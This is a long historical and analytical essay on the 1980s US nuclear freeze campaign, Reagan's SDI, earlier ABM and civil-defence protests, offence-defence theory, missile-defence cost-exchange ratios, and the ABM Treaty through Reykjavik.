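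Opinions about the shield were also rather shallow. In Finkelstein's poll, 90% wanted the government to defend them against Soviet missiles, but only 38% favoured "Star Wars" (the critics' nickname for SDI) and 37% opposed it. In the same poll, 60% thought the United States already had a defence against nuclear missiles. When Sindlinger asked three months later whether the country could protect itself from them, only 9% said yes and another 16% said they hoped so.

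In November 1984 Reagan won 49 states and 59% of the vote against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze. If voters felt roughly as Gallup's respondents had two months earlier, at least 37% of them both favoured a freeze and voted for Reagan, which would be more than 60% of his voters. The campaign had persuaded these people to support a freeze, but not to choose a president on that basis.

### Other reasons for the campaign's decline

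Maar thinks SDI may have done damage from which the campaign could not recover, but he also gives much of the blame to Congress. Activists had put enormous effort into winning the House vote on a freeze resolution, but it stopped no weapons. The resolution was so loose and non-binding that representatives could vote for it to please worried constituents and then vote for the MX missile.

A government commission probably did more than SDI to save the MX missile. In January 1983 Reagan asked a bipartisan group led by Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, to solve the missile's problems. In April it recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos, developing a smaller missile with one warhead, and continuing to seek arms agreements. Moderate Democrats could therefore support the MX as part of a package that included arms control, whereas SDI gave them no comparable reason to vote for it.

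Reagan also became harder to portray as a warmonger. In March 1983 he offered a compromise on missiles in Europe that would have let each side keep 300 warheads for the time being. By 1984 he was telling a story about a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, getting to know an American couple, Jim and Sally. Santese herself says that SDI weakened the movement together with this general change in Reagan's attitude to the Soviet Union, and the two are very difficult to separate.

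The Soviet Union hurt the campaign too. In September 1983 it shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, which made agreements with Moscow harder to defend.

The American economy was recovering at the same time. Peterson argues that the recession had helped the freeze campaign by making Reagan's military spending look especially unfair. Unemployment fell from 10.8% at the end of 1982 to about 7% by the 1984 election. The recovery would have helped Reagan against any opponent, whatever either candidate said about nuclear weapons.

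The campaign's success caused some of the damage. In California, Harold Willens, a wealthy supporter, ran the 1982 referendum campaign like a business and expected local activists to comply. The campaign spent about $2 million on advertising and won, but one activist complained that the money had done nothing to build networks that could produce 100 letters to Congress at short notice. Nationally, the freeze campaign had a "clearinghouse" in St. Louis instead of a headquarters with real authority, which made it hard to respond quickly to the president.

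The campaign then set up a political arm, Freeze Voter '84, to help defeat Reagan. Some activists preferred Jesse Jackson for the Democratic nomination, while others backed Mondale, who supported the freeze but never made arms control a central issue. Because the campaign had tied itself to the Democrats, their loss was also a defeat for the campaign, even though many of its supporters had voted for Reagan.

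The sequence of events suggests that SDI alone did not end the campaign. The great rally and the referendums all took place before the speech, and the campaign would have struggled to repeat them even without SDI. The speech also did not calm the country. In November 1983, eight months later, nearly 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war in Kansas. White House staff drew up 26 possible ways to respond, so they evidently did not believe that the promise of missile defence had ended the public's fear.

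SDI gave Reagan a hopeful answer to a question that had been hurting him, and the campaign never worked out how to attack it. But there is no good evidence that SDI reduced support for a freeze, and too much else changed in 1983 and 1984 to conclude that the campaign would have survived without it. In the terms of the campaign model, supporters seem to have valued the limit about as much as before, but they had more reason to doubt that another march or referendum would achieve it.

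### Did the campaign win anything?

Some historians think the anti-nuclear movement won more than it lost. The strongest evidence is Reagan's "zero option" of November 1981, an offer not to deploy new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union removed its own intermediate-range missiles. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who promoted the idea, was not keen on arms agreements and did not mind that the Soviets would probably refuse.

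But protest also influenced the offer. Reagan recalled that it "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", where thousands of people were demonstrating. According to Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement on the Administration of Ronald Reagan*, the State Department official Richard Burt told the activist Mary Kaldor, apparently with amusement, that the administration had taken the idea from the protesters' banners.

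In 1987 Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty that eliminated these missiles. Officials had made the offer partly to quieten protest, and some of them expected it to fail, but it became a real limit. Because Reagan had made the offer in public, he would have found it embarrassing to refuse when the Soviets finally agreed.

This was a victory for European protesters more than for the freeze campaign, and it also required a Soviet leader willing to agree. Lettow mainly credits Reagan, who had long believed that the weak Soviet economy would force Moscow to accept deep arms cuts. The two explanations are partly compatible, since protest may have influenced what Reagan offered while economic trouble influenced what Gorbachev accepted.

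Wittner argues that nuclear arms control has resulted primarily from a worldwide citizens' campaign. That is hard to reconcile with the test moratorium of 1958, when Eisenhower's scientists gave him military reasons to stop testing. Peterson thinks Wittner gives the freeze movement too much credit, because it failed to influence policy in Reagan's second term. The United States never adopted the freeze that Forsberg had asked for, and it deployed the MX and went on testing warheads until 1992. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan's refusal to confine SDI to the laboratory prevented a much larger agreement.

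### What SDI delivered

The administration's description of SDI was more modest than Reagan's speech. According to a government booklet from the mid-1980s, the research would allow a future president and Congress to decide in the early 1990s whether to develop and deploy a defence. Engineers were considering several layers of weapons, each attacking missiles at a different stage of flight. The first layer was especially attractive because destroying a missile while its engines were still burning would also destroy all its warheads. But those engines burn for only a few minutes, so the weapons would have to be in position and ready to fire almost immediately.

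For the 1986 fiscal year Reagan asked Congress for $3.7 billion. On 20 June 1985 the House voted on a series of alternatives:

| Proposed SDI budget | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| $954 million | 102 | 320 |
| $1.4 billion | 155 | 268 |
| $2.1 billion | 195 | 221 |
| $2.5 billion | 256 | 150 |
| $2.9 billion | 169 | 242 |
| $3.7 billion | 104 | 315 |

The House therefore cut Reagan's request by about a third, to $2.5 billion. Even the Republicans were divided, with 97 voting for the full amount and 83 against. But the reduced figure was still far more than the roughly $1.4 billion SDI had received the year before. Congress did not believe in the shield as Reagan had described it, but few members wanted to end research on missile defence.

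Reagan's promise that SDI would abolish nuclear weapons made the programme a good answer to the freeze. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, had predicted a "thoroughly reliable and total" defence, but General James Abrahamson, who ran the programme, said that a perfect defence was "not a realistic thing". Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat who supported the research, thought that Reagan's promise was damaging the programme. He called it "a trap", because the public would eventually learn that it was impossible and lose faith in SDI.

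Missile defence made some technical progress. In June 1984 an Army interceptor destroyed a dummy warhead over the Pacific after three failed attempts, although the Army had started that project before Reagan's speech. Teller's favourite idea, a laser powered by a nuclear explosion, never became a weapon. It had never fitted well with Reagan's vision of a defence that did not depend on nuclear weapons.

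In 1991 President George H. W. Bush reduced SDI's goal to stopping a limited attack of up to 200 warheads. In 1993, after the collapse of the Soviet Union, the Clinton administration ended SDI as a separate programme and concentrated on defences against shorter-range missiles.

Later programmes built on some of SDI's research, and in 2004 the United States began placing interceptors in Alaska and California to stop a handful of missiles from a country such as North Korea. A large Russian attack would still overwhelm them.

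## When did defence programmes strengthen the demand for limits?

SDI had no sites where freeze campaigners could protest, unlike an earlier American missile defence programme. In 1967 the Johnson administration decided to build an ABM system, and thousands of residents objected when the Army picked sites near large cities. Less than five years later, the United States signed the ABM Treaty. American civil defence also provoked protests in the early 1960s and early 1980s, but those protests are harder to connect to any agreement.

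### The system McNamara didn't want

On 6 December 1966 Robert McNamara and the Joint Chiefs met President Lyndon Johnson in Texas. The Soviet Union was installing anti-ballistic missiles around Moscow, and the Chiefs wanted to start on a system to protect 25 American cities, costing $10 billion over ten years, according to the Office of the Historian's *Draft Notes of Meeting* (1966). General Earle Wheeler, their chairman, said it might save 30 to 50 million lives. McNamara replied that the Soviets would add enough missiles to cancel the defence, and that both countries would spend more than $30 billion and end up no better off.

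But McNamara admitted that it was very hard to defend a policy that seemed to deny Americans protection. He guessed that 40% of Congress would back the Chiefs, 25% would oppose them and the rest could go either way. Johnson kept asking for a middle ground, and McNamara's fallback was a limited system that could protect American missile silos and stop an accidental launch, a small Soviet attack or the few missiles China might have by the late 1970s. Meanwhile, the government could find out whether Moscow would negotiate a freeze.

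In his budget message of January 1967, Johnson put off the decision on deploying the ABM and proposed talks, but set aside about $375 million in case they failed (Halperin, *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, 1972). By September there was still no agreement to talk, and an election was approaching. According to Primack and von Hippel's *Stopping Sentinel* (1974), Republicans were preparing to accuse Johnson of allowing a new "missile gap", the charge that had helped Kennedy win in 1960.

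McNamara announced the limited system in San Francisco on 18 September. He spent the first fourteen pages of his speech explaining why the arms race had made neither side safer, then said the United States would build a "thin" defence against China. He warned that people would press to expand it into a heavy one against the Soviet Union, and insisted that an arms agreement with Moscow was as urgent as ever, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967).

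Halperin, who worked for McNamara at the time, thought McNamara was not willing to break with the president over the issue. Krepon (2009), in *Hidden Agendas and Missile Defenses*, adds that a system aimed at China let Johnson respond to the Moscow ABMs without ruining the prospects for talks. China itself was a weak reason for the system. In August Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, had told him that American retaliation would probably deter the Chinese and that there was "no reason for panic" (*Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, 1967). Time's *The ABM* recalled people joking that the real enemy was the Republican Party.

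Sentinel, as the system became known, was therefore a concession to people who wanted more defence. It satisfied the military and took an issue away from the Republicans. According to the State Department, one White House official had warned that opponents of ABMs would see a thin system as "a foot in the door". The Pentagon does not seem to have thought much about how people living near the sites would react.

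### Bombs in the suburbs

Sentinel's main interceptor, the Spartan, would destroy incoming missiles by exploding a nuclear warhead of several megatons near them. Its range was about 400 miles, so it could protect a city from far away. Yet eight of the first ten areas the Army announced were near major cities. John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief, wanted to be able to expand Sentinel into the defence of cities against the Soviet Union that McNamara had rejected. Foster's deputy, Daniel Fink, said afterwards that he would have put the bases further out if he had foreseen the outcry.

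The Seattle site was inside the city, on an old Army base that was supposed to become a park. In Chicago, John Erskine, a physicist at the Argonne National Laboratory, read about the local plans in his community newspaper in October 1968. He and his colleagues studied the system for two weeks and then went to the press. On 3 December nearly 400 people attended a meeting in Westchester, a suburb where the Army was considering the town dump as a site. All but about 25 raised their hands against it, and one opponent was collecting signatures.

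The Army moved on to Libertyville, a more conservative suburb whose mayor thought it wise to trust the professionals. Lieutenant General Alfred Starbird assured residents that an accidental nuclear explosion was impossible. The Argonne scientists handed out maps of the 60 square miles that such an explosion would flatten. At the same meeting, Foster admitted that Sentinel might grow into a defence against Soviet missiles. A township supervisor had complained that the scientists didn't back up their claims, but was soon repeating them. The Army sent a team of speakers around the county, but gave up after about a month.

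Early in 1969, more than 2,000 people came to a meeting in Reading, Massachusetts. Senator Charles Percy of Illinois, who opposed Sentinel, was receiving up to 1,000 letters a week about it. His colleague Everett Dirksen, who had helped pass the 1963 test ban and had firmly supported Sentinel, now suggested "a cooler and more deliberate look".

Most of these residents wanted the missiles put somewhere else, which is different from wanting an arms limit. The Argonne scientists were mainly worried about the arms race and were rather disappointed that people cared more about a remote chance of an accident. They used the accident risk to "wake people up", as one of them put it, and argued that it might be at least as high as the risk of a missile attack on Chicago.

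Still, the protests helped politicians who did want a limit. Hubert Humphrey, Johnson's vice president, had chosen not to campaign against Sentinel in 1968. In February 1969 he came out against it and called for early talks with Moscow, according to *Humphrey Opposes Deployment of Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System* (1969). A Pentagon study found that newspapers which had supported Sentinel began to oppose it after the Chicago protests started. Time also gave the choice of sites as one reason an old argument had suddenly become heated, but noted that the coming defence budget might be the last chance to stop construction.

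### Safeguard and the tied vote

Defense Secretary Melvin Laird halted work on Sentinel in February 1969. On 14 March President Nixon moved the bases away from the cities and renamed the system Safeguard. Its main purpose was now to protect Minuteman missile silos against a Soviet attack.

This removed the suburbs' complaint. In North Dakota, where one of the first two bases would go, many people welcomed the construction money, and the builders lost only about a day's work to a later protest at the site. If opponents had objected only to having missiles near their homes, Safeguard should have passed easily.

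On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment by Margaret Chase Smith to stop spending on Safeguard. Vice President Spiro Agnew voted against it, though the tie alone would have defeated it. Opposition in the Senate had grown a great deal since June 1968, when senators rejected a delay to Sentinel by 52 votes to 34.

The administration had tried to make the 1969 vote easy by asking for only two bases and promising to seek more only when the technology had been shown to work. Laird argued that the best way to find out whether Safeguard worked was to build some of it. The next year the administration asked for more bases anyway, which angered many senators.

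| Year | What the administration wanted | What happened in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Two bases, in Montana and North Dakota | Approved after the tied Senate vote |
| 1970 | A third base in Missouri and early work on five more | Two further Minuteman bases narrowly approved in the Senate; a committee refused the other four |
| 1971 | The option of a base to defend Washington | Refused by the same Senate committee |
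| 1973 | A base to defend Washington | No funding |

Scientists told the Senate that an attacker could fool Safeguard with cheap decoys or destroy its radars, and that nobody could test the whole system realistically. They had made much the same case before 1969. *Stopping Sentinel* argues that the suburban protests made Congress willing to listen and to decide for itself. Its authors are physicists who wanted to encourage this kind of activism, so they may give their colleagues too much credit. The Vietnam War had also made many senators trust the Pentagon less.

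### Was Safeguard a useful bargaining chip?

The administration told senators that Safeguard was an essential "bargaining chip" for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in November 1969. A bargaining chip is something a government acquires to trade away. The idea was older than Safeguard; in 1967 a RAND Corporation analyst said of Sentinel that the United States had been "missing a card" (Time's *The Missing Card*).

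Soviet policy changed while the Americans were moving towards deployment. In March 1967 Moscow still denied that ABMs were destabilising, according to declassified records in Burr (2000), *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago*. In June 1968, three days after the Senate refused to delay Sentinel, the Soviet foreign minister announced that his government was ready to talk. By November 1969 Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, was arguing for limits because he worried that even a thin American system might grow into one that made it easier for the United States to strike first. Moscow would also have had less reason to limit its own ABMs if the Americans had offered nothing in return.

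But three days was very little time for the Soviet leadership to change its mind. Semenov was also worried about what the United States might build later, and a strong research programme could have caused the same worry. In January 1970 Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wanted to restrict the next stage of Safeguard to research and development to make a limit easier to negotiate. Later that year the White House won over wavering senators with a telegram in which Smith, who had either changed his mind or given way, called expansion essential to the talks.

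Officials also doubted that Safeguard would work. In January 1970 Laurence Lynn, who analysed weapons programmes for Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, warned Kissinger that critics could call it "a virtually worthless system". In April Lynn learned that Bell Laboratories, Safeguard's main contractor, doubted that the radars could tell warheads from decoys such as balloons. Kissinger still wanted to keep funding it, partly to strengthen his bargaining position in the talks. A weapon that works poorly can still be a useful bargaining chip if the other side fears it, but American scientists were describing Safeguard's faults at public hearings, and Soviet officials could read the transcripts.

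The administration was also reluctant to trade Safeguard away. In 1970 it proposed that each country defend only its capital, apparently expecting the Soviets to refuse. The Soviets liked the idea. Burr describes how Nixon and Kissinger then backed away from it and spent about a year seeking more sites. One American proposal would have allowed three bases for the United States and one for the Soviet Union. In the summer of 1971 Smith wanted to explore a complete ban, but Nixon told him to drop it. Kissinger did not believe that the Soviets would agree, and he may have been right, but the administration never properly tested the idea.

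The treaty that Nixon signed in May 1972 allowed each country two ABM sites, which a later agreement reduced to one. Laird told Congress that he had gone along with the treaty because, after three and a half years of trying, he no longer expected Congress to approve the full system. The prospect of American ABMs probably helped persuade Moscow to negotiate. There is much less evidence that building Safeguard helped, and American opponents of the system seem to have done at least as much to produce the limit. Congress later closed the North Dakota base against the wishes of President Gerald Ford's administration.

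### Shelters and drills

Civil defence made the danger feel even more immediate. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Kennedy asked Congress for more than $200 million, largely to find and stock fallout shelters in existing buildings. That September, Life magazine told readers that 97 people out of 100 could be saved. Newspapers and clergymen were soon debating whether a family would be justified in shooting neighbours who tried to force their way into its shelter. L. C. McHugh, a Jesuit priest, argued that it would. Kennedy asked for nearly $700 million the following year, but Congress gave him less than a fifth of it.

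Doctors in Boston founded Physicians for Social Responsibility in 1961. The next year they published a study in the New England Journal of Medicine of what a nuclear attack would do to their city. They estimated that each surviving doctor would face more than 1,000 injured people. A doctor who spent ten minutes on each patient and worked 20 hours a day would need over a week to see them all once. The group concluded that medicine could offer very little after a nuclear war and that doctors should help to prevent one.

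Drills provoked protests too. In 1955 New York began an annual air-raid drill during which the law required people to take cover, and a few dozen pacifists refused. In 1960 about 500 people, including mothers with small children, refused to take cover in one Manhattan park, and the protests were larger still in 1961. The government then stopped the drills.

It is hard to say how much any of this added to the demand for a test ban. On 1 November 1961 women demonstrated in about 60 American cities against nuclear weapons and testing. The shelter debate was at its height, but the Soviet Union had also just resumed atmospheric tests. Parents were worried about radioactive fallout in milk, a danger that would have been concrete to them even without civil defence programmes.

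### Evacuating the cities

In 1982 the Reagan administration proposed spending $4.2 billion on civil defence over seven years. The plan's main idea was "crisis relocation". If war seemed likely, about two-thirds of the population would have several days to leave probable targets for smaller towns. The Post Office prepared emergency change-of-address cards.

The federal government needed local officials to carry out this plan by directing traffic, opening schools and feeding evacuees, so councils had to discuss what a nuclear war would do to their town. Cambridge, Massachusetts, refused to take part and instead sent its residents a booklet about nuclear weapons. By the usual estimates, well over 100 local governments had refused by the mid-1980s. That was a small share of the country's nearly 39,000 counties, cities and townships, but the plan required cooperation along whole evacuation routes,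 and one large city's refusal could disrupt the arrangements of many towns.

Physicians for Social Responsibility, which had revived in the late 1970s, campaigned hard against crisis relocation. Kemper's *More Than a FREEZE* describes how physicians and physicists gave the peace movement data and projections to use against civil defence. Like the plan's supporters, they discussed safety, but they reached the opposite conclusion. Their expertise was useful in council meetings, as the Argonne physicists' had been, because local officials had little else with which to question a federal plan.

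A remark by Thomas K. Jones, a deputy under secretary of defence, also helped the plan's opponents. In a Los Angeles Times interview published in January 1982, he advised people to dig a hole, cover it with doors and pile three feet of dirt on top. "If there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it," he said. A Senate subcommittee called him to explain the remark, and the journalist Robert Scheer took a book title from it.

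Jones's advice to shelter in a hole under packed earth made people picture themselves there, which probably helped the freeze campaign more than it helped civil defence. He was right that the earth would offer protection. Three feet of it cuts the radiation from fallout about a thousandfold, which could save many people who were far enough from the explosions. But it would not protect people near a target, or provide survivors with food and medical care afterwards.

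For 1983, the administration requested $252 million for civil defence. Congress gave it about $148 million, slightly more than the year before. By 1985 the administration had largely given up on crisis relocation.

The evacuation plan's effect on antinuclear feeling is less clear. According to figures Kemper quotes, 275 city governments and 446 New England town meetings had passed freeze resolutions by the end of 1982. The plan gave activists another reason to put nuclear war on local agendas. But the freeze had won its first votes in Massachusetts in 1980, so the plan can only have strengthened an existing campaign.

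### Shelters that people accepted

Sentinel, the New York drills and crisis relocation all burdened particular people, who had to live near a warhead, take cover in the street or find room for evacuees. Those people could complain to a local council or newspaper. The Pentagon had been developing ABMs for about ten years before the protests began, and the research had never caused nearly as much anger. Most Americans also had to do little for SDI except pay taxes.

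Switzerland and Sweden are harder to explain. Swiss law has required shelters in new buildings since the 1960s, and the country now has enough places for its whole population. Sweden has room for about 7 million people. These programmes are highly tangible, and many Swiss families use their shelters for storage. Both countries have had large peace movements, but shelters were never their main target.

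How these countries shared the burden may have helped. Builders added shelters gradually to ordinary buildings, and most people could expect a place, so there was less reason to argue about whether to shoot neighbours who tried to get in. It may also have helped that neither country had nuclear weapons. Many Americans suspected that civil defence would make their own government more willing to fight a nuclear war, but the Swiss and Swedes were preparing for one fought by other countries.

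Britain did have nuclear weapons, and its experience was closer to the American one. In 1980 its government published *Protect and Survive*, a booklet that told households how to build a refuge indoors. The historian E. P. Thompson responded with a pamphlet called *Protest and Survive*, and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament grew from a few thousand members to tens of thousands within a few years. In 1982 the government called off a national civil defence exercise after about 20 county councils refused to take part. The booklet was not the only cause of this opposition, since new American missiles were then due to arrive in Britain.

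Another difference suggested by the campaign model is the chance of winning a limit. Americans and Britons could hope to change what their own governments did with nuclear weapons, but the Swiss had very little chance of stopping a war between the superpowers, so a shelter was a more sensible use of their money.

Sites near people's homes don't always cause protests in nuclear-armed countries either. In the 1960s the US Air Force put 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos, mostly on the Great Plains, and met little resistance, although the silos made nearby farms and towns obvious targets. Few people lived in these areas, and residents often welcomed the work. Libertyville had also been calm before the Argonne scientists arrived with their maps, but the areas around the silos had no similar group of local physicists with the time to explain what a warhead could do.

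## Why can missile defence lead a rival to build more missiles?

McNamara objected to missile defence because he thought the Soviet Union would build enough extra missiles to cancel it out. If he was right, a country could spend billions on defence and end up facing more warheads than before, with a rival less willing to sign an agreement limiting them. Whether that happens depends largely on what the weapons cost and what the rival thinks the defence is for.

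### The security dilemma

A country that arms itself out of fear can frighten its neighbours, who then arm themselves and leave everyone less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Jervis examined what makes it better or worse in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Charles Glaser pointed out in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that Jervis's argument explains how countries with compatible goals can still end up at war.

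Jervis thought that two things mattered most. One was whether attack or defence had the advantage. If defence is cheaper, a nervous country can protect itself for less than its neighbours would have to spend to threaten it. The other was whether neighbours can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress can't cross a border, but a tank can defend a country or invade one. Together these give four cases:

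| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours can't tell the weapons apart | The most dangerous case: precautions look like preparations for war, and striking first pays | Countries still alarm each other, but each can answer a threat cheaply |
| Neighbours can tell the weapons apart | A peaceful country can show its intentions, but an aggressor still has good prospects | The safest case: countries can buy protection without frightening anyone |

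During the Cold War, each superpower relied on its ability to retaliate. Jervis observed that this worked much like a strong defence, because an attacker could expect to be destroyed in return. A shield over one country's cities weakens the other's ability to retaliate. By this logic, an interceptor protecting a city counts as offensive and a submarine missile aimed at that city counts as defensive, so a missile shield does not belong in the safest case, even though it looks like a fortress.

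Interceptors around missile silos differ from city defences because they protect the ability to retaliate and leave cities exposed. But a rival can't easily tell how far a system will grow. The Pentagon's research chief wanted to be able to expand Sentinel, and Soviet negotiators worried about that kind of expansion.

### How a good defence can do harm

In *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* (1984), Glaser argued that missile defences could make war more likely even if they worked. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 300. In a full attack, 700 warheads would get through. But if one country strikes first and destroys 700 of its rival's warheads on the ground, the rival has only 300 left to retaliate with, and the attacker's defence can stop them all.

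Both countries can make this calculation. In a crisis, each would have a reason to fire first. In peacetime, each would want more missiles, or missiles that were harder to find. The defence in this example therefore damages two kinds of stability described by the Congressional Research Service (2025). "Crisis stability" means that neither side gains by using nuclear weapons first, and "arms race stability" means that neither gains by building more.

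Glaser also considered nearly perfect defences on both sides. If neither country could deliver any warheads, one that found a way to get a few dozen through would gain an enormous advantage, whereas a few dozen more make little difference when each can already deliver thousands. Both would therefore work very hard to find gaps in the other's shield and close gaps in their own. They would also have less reason to avoid a conventional war. A missile shield would not stop a bomb hidden in a ship.

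Reagan would have replied that the threat of retaliation can also fail to prevent war, and that a defence might then save millions of people. This is a serious point, because the danger from nuclear war depends on how many people would die as well as how likely it is. A defence that halved the deaths would be worth having unless it at least doubled the chance of war. Nobody knows how to estimate that chance nearly precisely enough to tell whether it would.

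### Can anyone measure the balance?

Jervis's scheme is of little use unless someone can tell whether attack or defence has the advantage. In 1998, Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed measuring this by dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces a defender needs to hold it. They argued that military planners already estimate how campaigns would go, so analysts could estimate this ratio too. Davis, Finel and colleagues challenged the theory in a set of published letters, *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory*, and Glaser and Kaufmann defended it.

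Keir Lieber joined the critics of offence-defence theory in 2000 and later wrote *War and the Engineers* (2005), a study of railways, artillery, tanks and nuclear weapons. He argued that the offence-defence balance is hard to determine and that leaders seldom chose war or peace because of it. Hitler's decision to go to war, for example, did not rest on a belief that tanks favoured the attacker.

Lieber's historical cases are a problem for general explanations of war. Measurement is much simpler for missile defence, because people can count and price interceptors and warheads. But nobody can know before a war how often the interceptors would hit.

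### What it costs to stop a warhead

Suppose a country spends $10 billion on 1,000 interceptors, each with an 80% chance of destroying a warhead. They stop 800 warheads, at a cost of $12.5 million per warhead. If the attacker can add a warhead for $8 million, including its share of the missile, it can add 800 for $6.4 billion, and as many warheads will get through as before the interceptors were built.

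The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender must spend to cancel one more unit of attack, divided by what that unit costs the attacker. Here it is 12.5 divided by 8, or about 1.6. If both sides keep spending, the attacker wins the race whenever the ratio is above 1.

| 1,000 interceptors against $8 million warheads | Warheads stopped | Cost of stopping each | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
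| $10 million each, one fired at each warhead | 800 | $12.5 million | 1.6 |
| Same price, two fired at each warhead | 480 | $20.8 million | 2.6 |
| Same price, one convincing decoy for every warhead | 400 | $25 million | 3.1 |
| $5 million each, one fired at each warhead | 800 | $6.3 million | 0.8 |

Firing two interceptors at each warhead raises the chance of stopping it from 80% to 96%, which matters a great deal if the warhead is heading for a city. But it uses up the interceptors twice as fast. Each interceptor works only once, so decoys help the attacker by using up the supply. Repairing a software flaw, by contrast, can block every later attack that relies on it.

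The attacker doesn't know the true success rate, and a cautious planner will assume the defence works well. Suppose the attacker fears a 95% success rate and buys 950 more warheads, but only 40% of the 1,000 interceptors hit their targets. The defence stops 400 warheads, so 550 more get through than if neither country had done anything.

A favourable cost ratio helps an attacker only if it can afford the extra warheads. A poor country such as North Korea might not be able to spend $6.4 billion on them, even if the United States had to spend more to stop them. North Korea would also have to decide that restoring the threat was worth the expense.

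### Nitze's test

In February 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan who had helped negotiate the ABM Treaty, turned this reasoning into a test for SDI. He said a missile defence should work, survive an attack on itself, and be "cost effective at the margin", meaning that adding to the defence had to be cheaper than adding enough weapons to overcome it. Otherwise, the defence would encourage the other side to build more weapons.

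Reagan adopted the criteria as policy that spring, and Congress made survivability and cost-effectiveness legal conditions for deploying SDI. No president ever certified that the system met them.

The defence in the example fails Nitze's test at $10 million per interceptor, but would pass at any price below $6.4 million. Satellites can also fail on survivability. If an attacker can shoot down a satellite for less than it costs to replace, the attacker can open a gap in the defence without building more warheads for use against cities.

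Nitze's test is mainly useful when a rival can afford to respond. A small defence could fail the test and still be worth buying as protection against an accidental launch, because the number of missiles launched by accident isn't chosen to overcome the defence.

### What rivals have done

By about 1970 the Soviet Union had 64 interceptors around Moscow. The United States was then introducing missiles with several warheads that could each hit a separate target. The Minuteman III carried three, and the submarine-launched Poseidon usually carried about ten. Putting several warheads on one missile was a cheap way to overwhelm a defence, and the Pentagon used the Soviet missile defence programme to justify doing so.

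American planners also targeted the defence itself, with more than 100 missiles assigned to Soviet ABM sites in 1968, according to a declassified military history. The interceptors meant to protect Moscow therefore probably put people living nearby in more danger.

Britain responded differently to Moscow's missile defences. Its Polaris submarine missiles carried three warheads each, and its governments wanted to be sure they could destroy Moscow. Under a secret programme called Chevaline, engineers replaced these with two tougher warheads and many decoys. Chevaline entered service in 1982 and cost about £1 billion, which the government did not disclose to Parliament until 1980. Moscow's defences therefore led Britain to spend a lot of money and carry fewer warheads, which is not quite what a simple arms-race theory would predict.

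The Soviet ABM system helped the American multiple-warhead programme win support, but the Air Force wanted multiple warheads to cover more targets, whether or not Moscow had a defence. The United States kept adding warheads after the ABM Treaty strictly limited Soviet defences. It had roughly 4,000 on long-range missiles and bombers in 1970 and about 10,000 a decade later.

### The ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty ruled out nationwide missile defences and capped interceptors at 100 per site. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union cut their allowance to one site each, and the Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. At an 80% success rate, 100 interceptors would stop 80 warheads, or 4% of an attack by 2,000, so neither superpower needed to build more missiles to compensate.

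Each government also wanted plenty of warning if the other began to cheat. Both agreed to ban the development, testing and deployment of ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, because a large radar further inland might guide interceptors. Large radars take years to build and are easy to see from satellites, which both sides agreed not to interfere with.

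This arrangement worked reasonably well when the Soviet Union broke the treaty. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Soviet government claimed for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 it admitted that the radar violated the treaty and agreed to take it down.

A companion agreement to the ABM Treaty froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit warheads, so both countries could keep adding warheads to each missile. Supporters of the treaty can argue that the build-up would have been larger if both sides had also been building missile defences. That is plausible, but no one can check it.

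### The American withdrawal

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He wanted defences against countries such as North Korea, and argued that the treaty belonged to the Cold War. The treaty ended in June 2002. Russian President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security.

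Russia responded by declaring that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The Russian parliament had approved START II only on condition that the ABM Treaty remained in force. By withdrawing, the United States therefore lost a limit it had wanted for years, although START II had never entered into force and might have failed for other reasons.

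But Russia's arsenal of deployed long-range warheads kept shrinking, and Russia signed new treaties with the United States in May 2002 and 2010. This is probably the best evidence against the idea that missile defence always starts an arms race. Russia was short of money, though, and the United States deployed only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, too few to threaten Russian retaliation.

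Russia did build weapons meant to avoid missile defences. In 2018 Putin presented a manoeuvring glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone, and described them as a response to the American withdrawal. He had other reasons to show off new weapons, including an election two weeks later. But a nuclear-powered cruise missile would have been of little use to planners who were not worried about future American defences.

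### Reykjavik

SDI affected negotiations long before the United States could have deployed it. When Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev offered to halve both countries' long-range nuclear forces and to remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe. By the second day, the two men were talking about abolishing all nuclear weapons.

Gorbachev would agree only if the United States confined SDI research to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the talks broke down over the issue, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts. Reagan offered to share the finished shield with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev replied that he could hardly believe this when the United States would not even share milking machines.

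This was a strange disagreement, because confining SDI to the laboratory for ten years might not have delayed a working shield by much. The programme was nowhere near producing one. Both leaders gave up an agreement over a defence that did not exist, which Reagan wanted to protect and Gorbachev wanted to prevent. An agreement to abolish nuclear weapons might well have collapsed later, but the proposed 50% cuts were quite practical, and the two countries did not sign a treaty on long-range forces until 1991.

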